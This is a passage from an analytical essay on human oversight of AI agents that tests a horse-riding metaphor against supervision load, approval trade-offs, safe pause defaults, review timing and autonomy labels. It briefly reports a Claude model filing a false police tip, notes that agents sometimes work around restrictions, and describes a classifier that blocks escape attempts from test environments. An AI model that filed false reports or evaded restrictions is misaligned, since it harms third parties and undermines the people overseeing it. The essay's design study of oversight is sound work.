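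The advantage disappears once an action affects other people. According to Fortune, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a police website on 18 July, and the police learned of it from Anthropic in early October, more than eleven weeks later. No harm seems to have come of it, because the site's spam filter flagged the tip and the site never forwarded it. But no human was in a position to correct the error at the time.

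Supervising several agents at once makes timing harder. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep at most six going, because

(20 + 4) / 4 = 6

With ten agents, every 24-minute cycle would produce questions that take 40 minutes to answer, so either the agents wait or the person answers too quickly to think the questions through. If the person instead watches the agents, dividing their attention equally, they have a one in ten chance of looking at the right screen when an agent does something irreversible. Riders have led a second horse by a rope, but the metaphor doesn't cover one person controlling ten agents at once.

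Riders also learn how their horses behave, but an agent may not behave consistently enough for its users to do the same. On the tasks with incomplete instructions, the DeepSeek model that did best on average in AM-Bench succeeded at least once in three identical attempts 39.9 per cent of the time, and in all three only 11.0 per cent of the time. Jarrahi and Ahalt rightly base trust on predictability, so users of such an agent have little reason to trust it.

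Bainbridge thought it impossible for a person to monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do. The horse metaphor suggests a partial answer, since riders can't run like a horse but most can still tell when it is going the wrong way. Likewise, an engineer who couldn't have written a script to move 200,000 customer records can check that they all arrived and that no phone number is blank. This kind of oversight depends on the result being easier to judge than the work is to do. That is often true of code with good tests, but it may not be true of a legal strategy or a research plan, where recognising a bad answer can take as much expertise as producing a good one.

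The last premise therefore holds for work that is slow to take effect, reversible and easy to check, if the supervisor oversees only a few agents. Outside those conditions, it gets weaker as agents improve, because people give better agents longer and harder tasks.

### When the human adds the error

De Winter's side of the Delft debate suggests that a human kept in the loop as a safeguard can make a good system worse. In the emergency-steering experiment, drivers who could resist the automation hit obstacles that it would have avoided on its own.

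The same can happen when a person approves an agent's actions. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the person catches, and f the share of good actions that the person mistakenly refuses. Approval is worth having only if

p·d × (cost of a wrong action) > (1 − p)·f × (cost of a mistaken refusal)

Suppose a person must approve each action an AI agent proposes, and one action in 1,000 is wrong. The person catches 13.6 per cent of wrong actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and mistakenly refuses one good action in 100. In 100,000 actions, the person stops about 14 wrong ones and 999 good ones. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a wrong action does at least 73 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. If the agent improves until one action in 10,000 is wrong, that threshold rises to about 735 times.

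Wiping a live database easily passes that test, but renaming a file doesn't. The calculation leaves out the time people spend approving actions, which weakens the case for requiring approval, and the chance that a refusal teaches the user something about the agent, which strengthens it. It also assumes that a refused action is lost, although the agent may find another way to do the same thing.

People can also give wrong answers. The AM-Bench estimates assume that asking a question recovers all the missing information. A user who doesn't know which data source is authoritative, or who replies in a hurry, would supply less than the table suggests.

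This is a reason to reserve human attention for the few decisions where the person knows something the agent doesn't, or where a mistake would have serious consequences, but not to remove people altogether. Someone still has to decide what the agent is for and whose data it may use, and in AM-Bench the agents couldn't supply the unstated rules for themselves.

### Proposals that survive

The five premises together don't hold well enough for the whole metaphor to apply to AI agents. But some of its design ideas depend on only one or two of the premises, and a few are useful because a premise fails.

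**A safe default when nobody answers.** An agent that needs an answer and doesn't get one should leave things in a recoverable state, usually by pausing with the old version still running. Since agents sometimes work around restrictions, the software harness should enforce the pause, in line with de Macedo's condition that a control mustn't depend on obedience. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar stop in the company's own tests. A classifier watches for attempts to escape the test environment, and when it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The argument for such a stop is based on what agents have done and doesn't depend on the horse metaphor.

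The strongest objection to having an agent stop and ask is that people will switch this behaviour off. If an overnight job has 20 steps and each has a 5 per cent chance of raising a question, the chance of finishing without one is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. An engineer who finds the work unfinished on about two mornings out of three will be tempted to grant permissions so broad that the agent never has to ask. It would help if the agent could continue with the parts that don't depend on the answer. Huang and colleagues recommend that harnesses let agents ask about a specific unresolved point before taking the actions that depend on it, which would make this possible.

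**Handovers at planned points.** If agents rarely ask about rules and nobody can watch them continuously, the next best thing is to fix in advance where the human looks. Suppose a mistake is equally likely at any moment of a task lasting T hours, with n evenly spaced reviews, the last of them at the end. The average delay before a review is

T / (2n)

If an agent makes a mistake during a four-hour task, a single review at the end comes two hours after the mistake on average, but four evenly spaced reviews cut that delay to half an hour. NASA's simplified flight system similarly made pilots confirm each new segment, and they noticed a silent failure much sooner.

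The objection to fixed review points is that mistakes don't occur at regular intervals, so the review that matters may come just after the irreversible step. In the database example, the error arose between the approval of the plan and the live run. Reviews should therefore come before costly actions rather than at set times, but *HiL-Bench* suggests that some obstacles will turn up where nobody planned for them. Frequent reviews also encourage the reflexive approval that makes prompts so ineffective. Evidence on the best timing for agents is thin, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* points out that the broader benchmarks for long tasks don't vary when clarification happens. The need for reviews has direct support, but the case for fixed points rests mostly on evidence from aircraft.

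Someone who runs several agents, each with different permissions, can easily forget which of them may send an email without asking. Each agent could always show its current level of autonomy as what the user has to do, whether that is to approve each step, answer questions, or watch for mistakes that nothing else will catch. The last duty matters most because no prompt will remind the user of it.

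This proposal rests only on an analogy with research on mode confusion in cockpits and cars, and the Strasbourg crew crashed despite having a mode display. A label would also have to simplify. For example, two agents could both show "asks before acting" even though a standing rule exempts most of what one of them does. A label that is wrong in the dangerous cases could be worse than none, because it gives the user a reason not to check.

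A rider can shorten the reins without stopping the horse. An AI agent could similarly let its user narrow its permissions, change a limit or ask for closer consultation while it keeps working. Users who can only leave an agent alone or halt it will probably leave it alone too long, just as a driver who can only switch the automation off may tolerate poor steering through a bend.

This too rests on analogy, and the analogy is weakest here. A driver can turn the steering wheel a little further at any moment and the car will take a slightly different path, but work on a computer often has no intermediate state. If the user changes the format for phone numbers after the agent has converted 90,000 of 200,000 records, an agent that switches smoothly to the new format will leave the database with both. Tightening permissions mid-task is safer than changing the goal, because a narrower permission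 affects only what the agent does next. When the goal changes, the agent probably needs to stop long enough to list what it has already done under the old one.
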